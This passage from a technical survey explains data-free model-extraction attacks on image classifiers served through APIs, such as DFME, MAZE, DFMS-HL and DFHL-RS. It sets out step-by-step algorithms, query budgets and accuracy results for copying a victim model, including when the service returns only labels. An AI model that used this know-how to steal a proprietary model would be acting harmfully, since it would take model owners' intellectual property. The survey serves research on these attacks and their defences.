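| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 10.0 | 92.5% |

The victim assigned most of the noise images to about three classes, so the copy learned little about the other seven. Liu and colleagues also mapped which regions of each image most influenced the victim, and the maps were nearly identical for every noise image. Sending more noise therefore mostly repeats what earlier queries revealed. Their noise copy did better than the other two groups' copies, but reached only 32.8 percent after 20 million queries.

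Realistic images are not enough either, since the celebrity faces produced a worse copy than noise did. As in the Knockoff Nets experiments, variety seems to matter more than realism, although entropy is an imperfect measure of variety. The house numbers had slightly lower entropy than the noise but produced a better copy.

### A generator trained on disagreement

The generator in both attacks is a small network with three convolutional layers, which apply the same filters across the whole image. A final tanh function keeps every pixel value between −1 and 1. The generator's weights are random at first, so its first images are little better than noise. The attacker then adjusts the weights so that it produces images on which the victim and the copy disagree, because the copy can still learn from those images.

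The idea comes from data-free distillation, in which the owner of a large model trains a smaller one without the original data. The owner can look inside the large model, but an attacker cannot.

Let $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ now stand for the full lists of scores that the victim and the copy give to image $x$, and let $G(r)$ be the image that the generator makes from random numbers $r$. If $L$ measures the disagreement between two lists, the attack tries to solve

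$$\min_{g}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\,L\big(f(G(r)),\,g(G(r))\big)\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_r$ means the average over random inputs to the generator. The attacker changes $G$ to make the disagreement larger and $g$ to make it smaller, in alternation:

1. The generator makes a batch of images. The attacker queries the victim, works out how changes to the images would affect the disagreement, and adjusts the generator's weights to increase it.
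2. With the generator fixed, the attacker makes new batches, queries the victim and trains the copy to match the answers. Both groups used five batches here for every one in the first step.
3. The attacker repeats both steps until the query budget runs out.

This resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), the usual method for training a generator against a second network. A GAN's generator learns to imitate a fixed collection of real images, but what this generator must produce keeps changing, because an image stops being useful once the copy has learned to match the victim on it. The images need not look like recognizable objects. Truong and colleagues saw no similarity between their generator's images and CIFAR-10 photographs, even late in the attack.

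A copy that trains only on the newest images can lose what it learned from earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. MAZE therefore stores every query with its answer and keeps retraining the copy on these pairs, which requires no further queries. This raised accuracy by 7.3 percent on average over four tasks.

### Comparing logits instead of probabilities

MAZE measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the standard attack. Truong and colleagues found that this works badly for training a generator. They compared logits instead, adding up the absolute differences (the L1 loss):

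$$L_{1}(x) = \sum_{k} |v_k - s_k|,$$

where $v_k$ is the victim's logit for class $k$ and $s_k$ is the copy's.

The two losses behave differently when the copy is close to the victim. The generator learns from the slope of the loss, which is how fast the disagreement changes as the image changes. With the divergence, each class contributes to this slope in proportion to the relative gap between the copy's probability and the victim's. If the probabilities are within 1 percent of each other, the contributions are at most about a hundredth of what they would be with the L1 loss, so the generator has almost nothing to learn from when good queries are hardest to find. With the L1 loss, each contribution has a factor of +1 or −1, however small the gap. Truong and colleagues support this with an approximate derivation and say that a rigorous proof would need further assumptions.

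Experimental results agree with the derivation. On CIFAR-10, DFME's copy reached 88.1 percent accuracy with the L1 loss and 76.7 percent with the divergence. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap using a different generator, with 88.5 percent for the L1 loss and 75.8 percent for the divergence.

The service returns probabilities, so the attacker has to work back to the logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

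$$\log p_k = v_k - \log \sum_j e^{v_j}.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so the logarithms equal the logits apart from one unknown constant per image. DFME removes the constant by subtracting the mean of the ten logarithms. This gives the true logits if their mean is zero.

For the first cat photograph, the logarithms are −0.415 for cat, −1.415 for dog and −4.415 for each other class, with a mean of −3.715. Subtracting the mean gives 3.3, 2.3 and −0.7, while the true logits were 4, 3 and 0. Every value is too low by 0.7, the mean of the true logits in this invented example. In the three trained networks that Truong and colleagues examined, that mean was at most about 0.00002, so the recovery was almost exact. The mean probably stays near zero because, during training, the cross-entropy loss raises some logits and lowers others by amounts that add up to zero.

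Using plain logarithms instead of the corrected values lowered the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.1 to 73.2 percent. The method fails if rounding has turned a small probability into zero, because zero has no logarithm.

### Estimating the gradient that the API does not return

To adjust the generator, the attacker needs the gradient of the disagreement, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each of the generator's weights. Write $\theta$ for these weights. By the chain rule,

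$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \times \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first factor is how the disagreement changes with the pixels. It depends on the victim's internals, so both attacks estimate it from queries. The second factor is how the image changes with the generator's weights, and the attacker can calculate it exactly because the generator runs on the attacker's own computer. Estimating slopes for the image takes far fewer queries than for the weights directly, because a small colour image has only 3,072 numbers while a generator can have millions of weights.

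The method, zeroth-order gradient estimation by forward differences, works like the earlier test of brightening one pixel, except that the attacker moves the whole image a tiny distance in a random direction:

$$\hat{\nabla} L(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x + \epsilon u_i) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

In this formula, $x$ is the image, $d$ is the number of values in it, and $m$ is the number of directions tried. Each direction $u_i$ is a random unit vector with $d$ entries. The step size $\epsilon$ is 0.001 in both attacks. The fraction is the slope along $u_i$. Multiplying by $d$ corrects for each direction capturing, on average, only $1/d$ of the gradient.

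Suppose an image had two pixels, and the disagreement rose at a rate of 3 with the first pixel and 4 with the second. The true gradient is then (3, 4). If the first direction happens to be (1, 0), the measured slope is 3 and the estimate is 2 × 3 × (1, 0) = (6, 0). If the second direction is (0, 1), its estimate is (0, 8). The average of the two estimates is (3, 4). The first estimate alone would be inaccurate but would still point towards greater disagreement.

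The altered image $x + \epsilon u_i$ might have pixel values outside the range that the service accepts. Both attacks avoid this by altering the values just before the generator's final tanh step, which then maps them into that range.

Each image used to train the generator costs $m + 1$ queries, one for the image itself and one for each direction. Training the copy costs one query per image. If a round trains the generator on $n_G$ batches and the copy on $n_C$ batches, with $B$ images in a batch, it uses

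$$B\,\big(n_G(m+1) + n_C\big)$$

queries. DFME has batches of 256 images, one generator batch, five copy batches and a single direction. A round therefore costs 256 × (2 + 5) = 1,792 queries, of which 71 percent go towards training the copy. MAZE has batches of 128 and ten directions, so a round costs 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries and only 31 percent train the copy.

These query counts rule out small query budgets. *DiMEx* calls the early phase, when an untrained generator sends noise, a "cold start" and avoids it by using a pretrained image generator. Its smallest budget, 2,000 queries, would be enough for only one round of DFME.

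DFME can steal a model even when it estimates each gradient from a single random direction. With one direction, it needed 10.04 million queries to reach 85 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and with ten directions it needed 20 million. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically lies about 89 degrees away from the true gradient, so almost all of each update is irrelevant movement. The small part that follows the gradient is evidently enough if the attacker repeats the update thousands of times. When Truong and colleagues removed this advantage by reversing the sign of the estimate at random half the time, accuracy never rose above 20 percent.

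Kariyappa and colleagues had less success with few directions. On CIFAR-10, with 20 million queries, their copies were best with ten directions and worse with five or one, though fewer directions helped on easier tasks. The small gradients of their divergence loss may explain the difference, but neither group tested this. Kariyappa and colleagues also ran MAZE with the victim's true gradient, which a real attacker would not have. This improved the copies by only 3.8 percent on average at reduced budgets, and by a negligible amount at 30 million queries.

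Some services reveal the gradient in the explanations they return with predictions, which can show how strongly each pixel affects the answer. *MEGEX* (2021) describes a data-free attack that uses these explanations directly in training the generator. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, the MEGEX attack reached 81.13 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, while a reproduction of DFME needed 20 million.

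### What the attacks achieved

The table gives the main results that each group reported for its own attack.

| Attack and task | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME, CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| DFME, house numbers | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| MAZE, CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% |
| MAZE, house numbers | 30 million | 95.25% | 94.32% |
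| MAZE, traffic signs | 30 million | 97.43% | 88.31% |
| MAZE, clothing | 30 million | 91.04% | 82.9% |

Earlier attempts to steal a deep CIFAR-10 classifier without images had done no better than guessing, so these attacks were a large advance. But they required very large numbers of queries, and 20 million queries would have cost $10,000 at Google's 2016 minimum price.

Real photographs again worked far better than generated images. Truong and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, and that copy reached 93.5 percent accuracy, five points higher than DFME's, with one four-hundredth of the queries. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of photographs, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection.

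MAZE needs fewer queries when it has a few real images. Kariyappa and colleagues gave it 100 of the victim's training images and trained the generator both to imitate them and to make the victim and the copy disagree. The attack then needed 10 million queries instead of 30 million to reach 90 percent of the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 1.25 million instead of 30 million on traffic signs.

DFME works poorly when the victim has many classes. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (Beetham, Kardan and colleagues, 2023) reports that DFME's copy of a CIFAR-100 classifier reached 26.46 percent accuracy after 20 million queries, compared with the victim's 77.99 percent. The disagreement objective does not make the generator cover every class, and with a hundred classes it can easily leave out many.

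Later papers often give MAZE a much lower score than the one above. For example, the comparison table in Sanyal and colleagues' paper lists 45.60 percent for MAZE on CIFAR-10, against 88.10 percent for DFME. Kariyappa and colleagues' own result for MAZE is 89.85 percent. The lower figure comes from Truong and colleagues, who tried to reproduce MAZE from its description after Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code. They labelled the number as a best-effort reproduction, but Sanyal and colleagues repeated it without that label.

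The two experiments also used different victim models, copy models and query budgets. Truong and colleagues stopped at 20 million queries, while Kariyappa and colleagues needed 30 million to reach even 90 percent of their victim's accuracy. These differences can explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. The 45.60 percent is best read as a failed replication, which gives some reason to doubt MAZE but doesn't measure how well it works.

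Attempts to reproduce DFME have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues reran it with 20 million queries and got 86.9 percent accuracy against a victim with 93.0 percent, close to the original result. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, got only 59.09 percent with 30 million queries. They had trained the victim on images whose pixel values were not scaled to the generator's range of −1 to 1, reasoning that an attacker would rarely know the exact range. This mismatch may have caused the poor result, but it may also be harsher than what a real attacker would face, since a service that accepts ordinary image files does the scaling itself.

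### Why the estimate fails with hard labels

Forward differences work only if a small change to the image slightly changes the victim's output. A hard label almost always stays the same, as in the pixel example, so the difference $L(x + \epsilon u_i) - L(x)$ comes only from the copy, whose slopes the attacker could have calculated without any queries.

Very occasionally, the step crosses the decision boundary and the label changes from "cat" to "dog". If the label is treated as a probability of 1, cat drops from 1 to 0 and dog rises from 0 to 1, so a loss that adds up absolute differences can jump by as much as 2. The formula divides this jump by 0.001 and multiplies it by 3,072, which gives an estimate of about 6 million along that direction. This estimate doesn't measure how steep the victim's output is, since halving the step size would double it. The attacker therefore gets zero from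 nearly every query and a huge, almost arbitrary value from the rest.

A longer step would cross the boundary more often, but would show only that a boundary lies somewhere within that distance. DFME's logit recovery also fails, because it would require taking the logarithm of zero. Kariyappa and colleagues say that hiding the probabilities would be a natural defence against MAZE. They add that this would make gradient estimation harder but not necessarily impossible, since other numerical methods work from labels.

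Beetham and colleagues ran DFME with probabilities and with only labels to measure how much worse it performs without probabilities. For the label-only version, they replaced the L1 loss with one better suited to labels so that DFME would perform as well as possible.

| Task | Victim | DFME with probabilities | DFME with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.66% | 99.15% | 97.85% |
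| House numbers | 96.20% | 95.33% | 93.87% |
| Traffic signs | 97.21% | 96.35% | 85.69% |
| Clothing | 93.84% | 85.17% | 48.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.10% | 68.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.99% | 26.46% | 6.91% |

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the CIFAR-10 figure was 56.35 percent. The attack remains most effective on digits and house numbers, but this is weak evidence that the generator still works there, because noise alone could copy most of a house-number classifier.

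The bad gradient estimate explains only part of the drop on CIFAR-10, because labels also give the copy less information about each image. Beetham and colleagues' attack avoids estimating this gradient by training the generator on disagreement between two copies, and it still lost 12.6 points when they switched to labels, compared with 19.7 for DFME. If the two attacks are otherwise comparable, the bad estimate accounts for roughly a third of DFME's drop.

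### Knowing when to stop

Attackers without the victim's test set can't measure how good their copy is, which matters more here because the copy doesn't improve steadily. Nguyen and colleagues reran the attack from *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023), which also trains its generator on disagreement between copies. On CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy was 51.43 percent after 7.4 million queries and 74.10 percent after 8.8 million.

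Nguyen and colleagues attribute these swings to the generator's updates, each of which changes the kind of image the copy trains on. While the copy adapts to the new images, it can get worse at classifying real photographs, which it never trains on.

The generated images cannot replace a test set because training keeps changing the generator to produce images on which the models disagree. Lower agreement could therefore mean that the copy has become worse or that the images have become harder. An attacker who stops when the budget runs out gets whatever accuracy the copy has then.

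Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, MetaDFME, makes the generator change more slowly. It uses meta-learning, a way of finding starting weights from which a network can adapt to a new task in a few steps. The attacker keeps a lasting set of generator weights $\theta$. In each round, the program makes a temporary version of these weights, adjusts it for two steps to increase disagreement, and uses the adjusted generator, with weights $\hat\theta$, to make the queries. It then moves the lasting weights only part of the way towards the temporary ones:

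$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,(\hat\theta - \theta),$$

where $\beta$ sets how far they move. The lasting weights should come to represent what useful queries have in common from round to round, so that successive batches differ less. MetaDFME also retrains the copies on up to a million stored queries. It needs only hard labels, because it measures disagreement between two copies and so has no victim gradient to estimate.

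On CIFAR-10, with 10 million queries, MetaDFME ended at 85.24 percent accuracy and DisGUIDE at 81.82 percent, compared with 95.55 percent for the victim model. On CIFAR-100, they ended at 56.42 and 50.21 percent, compared with 77.28 percent for the victim. Nguyen and colleagues also averaged the accuracy over each quarter of the CIFAR-10 attack to show what accuracy an attacker could expect if they stopped at a random moment.

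| Part of the query budget | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 41.90% ± 3.48 | 54.39% ± 5.50 |
| Second quarter | 61.20% ± 2.01 | 76.37% ± 0.46 |
| Third quarter | 73.40% ± 0.80 | 81.52% ± 0.25 |
| Last quarter | 80.94% ± 0.73 | 82.95% ± 0.35 |

MetaDFME is less steady at first, perhaps because the generator has not yet found any common features, and steadier afterwards. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, which understate the risk of stopping either attack at a bad moment. DisGUIDE fell to 51.43 percent at 7.4 million queries, in the third quarter, where its average is 73.40 percent and the interval is only 0.80 points either side. The interval measures how precisely the average is known, but the attacker ends up with a single copy, which can be far from that average.

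An attacker using MetaDFME also needs test data to choose its settings. Nguyen and colleagues chose two adjustment steps after comparing accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 81.00 percent with one step, 85.24 with two and 83.22 with five. The difference between one step and two is larger than MetaDFME's lead over DisGUIDE, and an attacker without test images could not have measured it. DFME has the same weakness. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy can be sensitive to such settings, and that their 20 million queries do not include those used to find them.

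## Stealing with labels only and no data

When a service returns only labels, the attacker can no longer estimate how the victim's output changes with the pixels, so the generators in DFME and MAZE get almost no training signal. The earliest attacks built for this setting instead used thousands of queries on each image to measure its distance from the decision boundary. Most later ones use the copy to evaluate the generator's images, which requires no queries but works badly while the copy is still inaccurate. Since 2025, some researchers have skipped training a generator and used one already trained on photographs from the web.

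### Measuring distances to the boundary

Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, replaced the missing probabilities with distances. If an image of a cat lies close to the boundary with "dog", the victim presumably gives dog a fairly high probability, so an attacker who measures the distance can work back to a soft label. The method, usually called ZSDB3KD, has no generator and starts from images of random noise. For each image, the attacker looks for the nearest point on the boundary:

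1. Take a noise image that the victim labels "cat" and another that it labels differently, and find a boundary point between them by bisection.
2. Take 200 tiny random steps from that point and record which side of the boundary each one lands on. Averaging the steps, with a minus sign for those that land on the cat side, gives the approximate direction that leads straight across the boundary.
3. Move a little in that direction, then bisect back towards the original image. The new boundary point is closer to the image than the old one.
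4. Repeat until the distance stops shrinking or the search has used 5,000 queries.

Wang then moves the noise image away from this nearest point and searches again, repeating this up to 100 times for a CIFAR-10 victim. Wang reasons that training pushes the boundary away from real photographs, so images far from it should resemble the training data. When the victim was trained on handwritten digits, recognisable digits gradually appeared in the noise.

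The distances then become soft labels. For an image of class $c$, let $r_k$ be its distance from the boundary with class $k$. Each class gets a score:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad s_k = \frac{1}{r_k S^2}, \qquad \text{where } S = \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{1}{r_k}$$

Suppose a cat image lies 3 from the boundary with dog and 12 from each of the other eight boundaries. Then $S$ is 1, and the scores are 1 for cat, 0.33 for dog and 0.08 for each of the rest. A softmax at Wang's temperature of 0.3 turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.07 and 0.03. Doubling all the distances would double all the scores, making the label more confident.

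On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 59.46 percent accuracy, compared with the victim's 79.30 percent. A copy trained on labels for plain noise reached 13.53 percent. Much of the improvement came from adding shifted, flipped and rotated versions of each finished image. Without them, accuracy was 37.58 percent.

The method is too expensive to be a practical attack. Sanyal and colleagues estimate that it needs about 4 billion queries, which would have cost $2 million at Google's 2016 minimum price. Wang gives no total, but the attack's settings make that estimate plausible. One full search for each of the 80,000 images it made would take 400 million queries, and each image needs many searches.

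### Letting the copy guide the generator

Sanyal and colleagues cut the number of queries about 500-fold with an attack called DFMS-HL (data-free model stealing, hard label). The attacker can't compute the victim's gradient, so the attack uses the copy's gradient, which the attacker can compute exactly. The copy should become a better stand-in for the victim as the attack goes on.

The generator in this attack has two goals. The first is to make images that resemble some collection the attacker has, which may be unrelated photographs or drawings of random shapes. As in an ordinary GAN, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the collection from the generator's images. Its output $D(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ comes from the collection. The second goal is to make images of all classes equally often. Let $b_k$ be the probability that the copy gives to class $k$, averaged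 over a batch of images. The generator's loss is

$$L_{\text{generator}} = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(r))\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_k b_k \log b_k,$$

where $\lambda$ is 500 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. The sum is the entropy with its sign reversed, so it is lowest when the classes are balanced. The copy's loss is $-\log q_c$, the hard-label loss from the standard attack, averaged over the generator's images.

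A round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator makes a batch of images, and the copy classifies them. Suppose the copy's average probability is 0.55 for ship and 0.05 for each of the other nine classes. The sum in the generator's loss is then −1.68, compared with −2.30 for a balanced batch.
2. The attacker's program works out how each pixel affects both parts of the loss and adjusts the generator to make fewer ships while still fooling the discriminator. It also trains the discriminator to tell the new images from the collection. None of this requires a query.
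3. With the generator fixed, the program makes a new batch, asks the victim for the labels and trains the copy on them, at a cost of one query per image.

Before the first round, the attacker trains the generator on the collection alone and uses 100,000 queries for two preliminary copies. The rounds then take 8 million queries on CIFAR-10.

Both parts of the generator's loss matter. The class-balance term raised the copy's accuracy by about 6 points. In a test with small networks, switching off the discriminator's training lowered accuracy from 67.03 to 57.06 percent, and the generator's images degenerated.

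Oliynyk and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who has photographs for training a generator could send them to the victim instead. A comparison by Sanyal and colleagues suggests that the generator is still worth training. They used photographs from CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10, and a victim with 82.5 percent accuracy. Knockoff Nets, which sends the photographs themselves and receives probabilities, produced a copy with 65.70 percent accuracy from 40 classes and 46.60 percent from ten. DFMS-HL, which trains a generator on the photographs and receives only labels, reached 76.02 and 71.36 percent. Ten classes of CIFAR-100 contain only 5,000 training photographs, but a generator trained on them can make millions of different images, if the attacker can send that many queries.

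### How a poor copy misleads the generator

At the start of an attack, the copy's predictions bear little relation to the victim's. The generator might make images that the copy spreads evenly over ten classes while the victim labels nearly all of them "frog". DFMS-HL uses preliminary copies to reduce this problem, and the attack seems able to recover from a weak start. When Sanyal and colleagues used grey shapes, the preliminary copy had 44.57 percent accuracy, compared with 37.31 percent for coloured shapes. By the end of the attack, the difference was only about 1 point.

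Even with a better copy, a generator trained against it for too long can find images that exploit the copy's quirks, much as adversarial examples do, and reveal little about the victim. In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) report that many attacks also waste queries by training the generator to make images that the copy classifies with confidence. The victim often assigns these images the same labels, so the queries barely improve the copy.

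Rare classes are a bigger problem when the API returns only labels, because probabilities include a number for every class. With hard labels, the copy learns about deer only from images that the victim labels "deer" and from images that the copy might otherwise have mistaken for deer. The generator's first images in DFMS-HL included very few examples of three of the ten classes. The class-balance term corrected this, though it relies on the copy's class counts being correct.

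### Two copies, or images near the boundary

Nothing in the generator's loss in DFMS-HL favours images on which the victim and the copy disagree, as Beetham and colleagues point out. Their own attack, Dual Students, trains two copies on the same labels and trains the generator to make the two disagree. Let $f$ be the victim's output for an image and $g_1$ and $g_2$ the outputs of the copies. By the triangle inequality,

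$$\|g_1 - g_2\| \leq \|g_1 - f\| + \|g_2 - f\|.$$

If the copies' outputs for an image are far apart, at least one must be far from the victim's, so the image is worth a query. But copies that agree can both be making the same mistake, and the generator isn't trained to find images where this happens.

The generator needs no queries, so the attack uses five-sevenths as many as DFME for the same number of training rounds. With labels only, the attack reached 78.72 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 10 points more than DFME, but only 9.77 percent on CIFAR-100. The attacker doesn't need to know the number of classes in advance. In one test, Beetham and colleagues added an output to the copies whenever the victim returned a new label, and the attack still reached 74.95 percent on CIFAR-10.

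Combining the two methods can improve accuracy. Beetham and colleagues trained a finished DFMS-HL copy further with Dual Students for a million queries, which raised its accuracy from 79.61 to 85.06 percent. On CIFAR-100, the same additional training added less than a percentage point.

Pei and colleagues aimed to use far fewer queries. Their generator favours images that the copy classifies with low confidence, because the victim's label is more likely to differ from the copy's on these. It is also designed to vary the images within each class. To get more training data without further queries, they flip or rotate an image if the victim's label matches the copy's prediction, and assume that the label still holds.

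Pei and colleagues' copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 43.86 percent accuracy with 30,000 queries, and their copy of a CIFAR-100 classifier reached 22.32 percent with 200,000. These copies are poor, but other attacks did worse in the same tests with several times as many queries. Pei and colleagues also trained a digit classifier on Microsoft's Azure service, which doesn't disclose the architecture, and attacked it through the public interface. They needed 20,000 queries to match the accuracy an earlier attack reached with 100,000.

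Their ablation suggests that variety matters most, as with the noise and celebrity faces in earlier experiments. The method's central idea is the term that favours undecided images, but that term alone gave only 23.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The term for variety alone gave 40.8 percent, and adding flips and rotations raised this to 41.9 percent. Also adding the term for undecided images raised accuracy by only another 1.9 points.

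### What the missing probabilities cost

Sanyal and colleagues also built DFMS-SL, a version of their attack that uses probabilities. The table compares the two versions on a CIFAR-10 victim model with 95.59 percent accuracy.

| Collection that the generator imitates | Labels, 8 million queries | Probabilities, 20 million queries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from 40 unrelated classes | 92.06% | 93.96% | 1.90 |
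| Photographs from 10 unrelated classes | 85.53% | 90.88% | 5.35 |
| Random shapes | 84.51% | 91.24% | 6.73 |

The gap between attackers with labels and attackers with probabilities widens as the images get worse. When shapes replaced the photographs from 40 classes, the attacker with labels lost 7.6 points, while the attacker with probabilities lost only 2.7. An attacker with labels and varied photographs also did better than one with probabilities and only shapes.

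The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. DFMS-SL, the version with probabilities, made two and a half times as many queries, although in a test with smaller networks, Sanyal and colleagues found that the label-only attack stopped improving within 8 million queries. The two versions also use different losses. DFMS-SL compares logits, as DFME does. When Sanyal and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, its accuracy with shapes fell to 88.40 percent, which reduced the gap from 6.7 points to 3.9.

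A rerun by Beetham and colleagues adds to the uncertainty. Their label-only copy reached 79.61 percent, about 5 points below the original result. For the version with probabilities, they report 88.51 percent in the paper but 83.02 percent in its supplement, so the gap between the two versions could be from 3.4 to 8.9 points.

The images that the generator imitates matter much more when the classifier has a hundred classes. Sanyal and colleagues used 10 million queries to attack a CIFAR-100 classifier with 78.52 percent accuracy. Their label-only copy reached 72.83 percent accuracy when the generator imitated CIFAR-10 photographs and 43.56 percent when it imitated shapes. The first result somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are closely related.

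The size of the shapes also affects the copy's accuracy. The drawings contain up to 50 triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses on a plain background. Against a slightly less accurate victim, large shapes gave a copy with 80.34 percent accuracy, small shapes gave 56.30 percent, and a mixture gave 85.92 percent. An attacker without test photographs would have had to guess which to use, and a bad guess could have lowered the copy's accuracy by nearly 30 points.

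### Stealing resistance to adversarial examples

Some providers use adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that small alterations no longer change its prediction. This takes much more computing power than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so the resulting robustness is valuable to steal. Yuan and colleagues designed DFHL-RS (data-free hard-label robustness stealing) to copy both the robustness and the accuracy.

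A model is robust if its decision boundary stays far enough from ordinary images that a small alteration can't reach it. A copy that puts the boundary in the same places should therefore be robust too, and the most useful queries for learning its position are images close to it. Yuan and colleagues call theirs high-entropy examples. They start with a synthetic image $x$ and change it ten times by

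$$x \leftarrow x + 0.03\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(g(x))\big),$$

where $H(g(x))$ is the entropy of the copy's probabilities for the image. Each step moves every pixel value up or down by 0.03, whichever makes the copy less certain. An image that the copy gives a 99 percent chance of being a cat and a 1 percent chance of being a dog has an entropy of 0.06. At 50 percent each, the entropy is 0.69, and the image lies on the copy's boundary between the two.

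An earlier method pushed each image towards equal probabilities for all the classes. In a two-dimensional example with four classes, its queries clustered where all the boundaries meet, while the high-entropy examples spread out along the boundaries. Both methods have the same final target, because equal probabilities have the highest entropy, but they take different routes to it and are in different places after ten steps.

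The full attack runs for 300 epochs, each with two stages:

1. **Making images.** The program picks random target classes for a batch of 256 images. It then adjusts the generator and its random inputs for ten steps so that the copy assigns those classes, with a class-balance term like the one in DFMS-HL. The finished batch goes into a memory bank, which keeps every image made so far.
2. **Training the copy.** The program draws 256 images at random from the whole bank, crops, flips or rotates them and adds noise, and turns them into high-entropy examples. It sends these to the victim and trains the copy on the labels. It does this 500 times per epoch.

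The first stage makes no queries, so the total is 300 × 500 × 256, or 38.4 million. The bank holds only 76,800 images at the end, so the attack queries an average of about 500 altered versions of each image. The bank is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, like the stored queries in MAZE. Yuan and colleagues didn't test the attack without the bank, so its contribution is unknown.

To avoid images that suit only the current copy, they limited the generator to ten steps per batch, shifted and flipped its images during training, and used label smoothing, which aims for somewhat less than full confidence from the copy in the target class. Leaving out the shifts and flips lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and leaving out the smoothing lowered it by 0.8.

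The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a model still classifies correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, changes each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 82.57% | 47.91% |
| Copy, DFHL-RS | 77.86% | 39.51% |
| Copy, queries pushed towards equal probabilities | 74.24% | 34.41% |
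| Copy, adversarial examples as queries | 67.78% | 27.89% |
| Copy, adversarial training on the synthetic images | 36.15% | 11.43% |

The copy kept 94 percent of the victim's accuracy and 82 percent of its robust accuracy. Applying adversarial training directly to the copy was by far the worst option. Halving the number of queries lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points and robust accuracy by 3 to 5 points, depending on which part of the training Yuan and colleagues cut.

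Using entropy as the target may contribute less than it is credited with. In a separate test with real photographs as starting images, replacing it with the equal-probabilities target lowered robust accuracy by only 0.7 points. Limiting how far the images could change, as the earlier method did, lowered robust accuracy by 3.1 points. An attacker who doesn't care whether the queries look natural doesn't need this limit.

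The copy is also useful for planning further attacks. Yuan and colleagues used it to make adversarial examples, and 24.59 percent of them fooled the victim. With the same limit on alterations, the success rate was 14.52 percent for examples made with a DFMS-HL copy, 24.33 percent with a model trained on the victim's original data, and 31.25 percent with full access to the victim.

### Images from pretrained generators

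All these attacks spend many of their queries on images that look nothing like photographs. A pretrained diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion makes realistic pictures from the start. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker prompts Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by each class name, makes 200,000 images and shrinks them to the victim's image size. Before making any query, the attacker trains the copy on these images, using the class names from the prompts as labels. The attacker then sends some of the images to the victim and continues training the copy on the labels it returns.

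| Victim's task | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 93.9% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 200,000 | about 93% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 79.9% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 79.9% | 60.5% |
| Ten kinds of bird | 30 | 92.5% | 73.6% |

Compared with zero queries, 5,000 queries to the victim raised the copy's accuracy by about one point, to 81.5 percent. The copy of the bird classifier can't have learned much from 30 labels either, three per class. In these cases the attacker mostly trained an independent classifier on generated pictures and stole very little from the victim.

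The labels added little because the attacker could predict most of them. The victim will label most pictures made from the prompt "a photo of a cat" as "cat", for example. The copy that reached 88.8 percent in the earlier comparison used the same number of queries but received full probabilities, and the victim's answers added about 8 points instead of one. Labels become more useful when the attacker can get more of them or when the prompts are less reliable. On CIFAR-100, 150,000 labels added 15 points.

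High fidelity doesn't prove theft in such cases. If a model classifies 80.6 percent of test images correctly and the victim classifies 93.9 percent correctly, they must agree on at least 74.5 percent, because both are right on that many. Oliynyk and colleagues measured about the same fidelity after 45,000 queries with generated images. To show that an attack took something from the victim, researchers need to report how well the copy performed before the first query.

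*DiMEx* (2026) describes a more elaborate search that doesn't take class names as input. Stable Diffusion builds each picture from a compact list of numbers, its latent code. The attack uses Bayesian optimisation to look for codes whose pictures leave the victim uncertain. This method keeps a running estimate of which codes are promising and uses it to pick the next one. The attack makes slight variations of each promising code, queries the victim with the resulting pictures and trains the copy on the answers. The table gives the copy's agreement with the victim when the service returns only labels.

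| Victim's task | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 52.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| Traffic signs | 55.4% | 86.3% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs, ten classes) | 45.2% | 71.4% | 80.8% |
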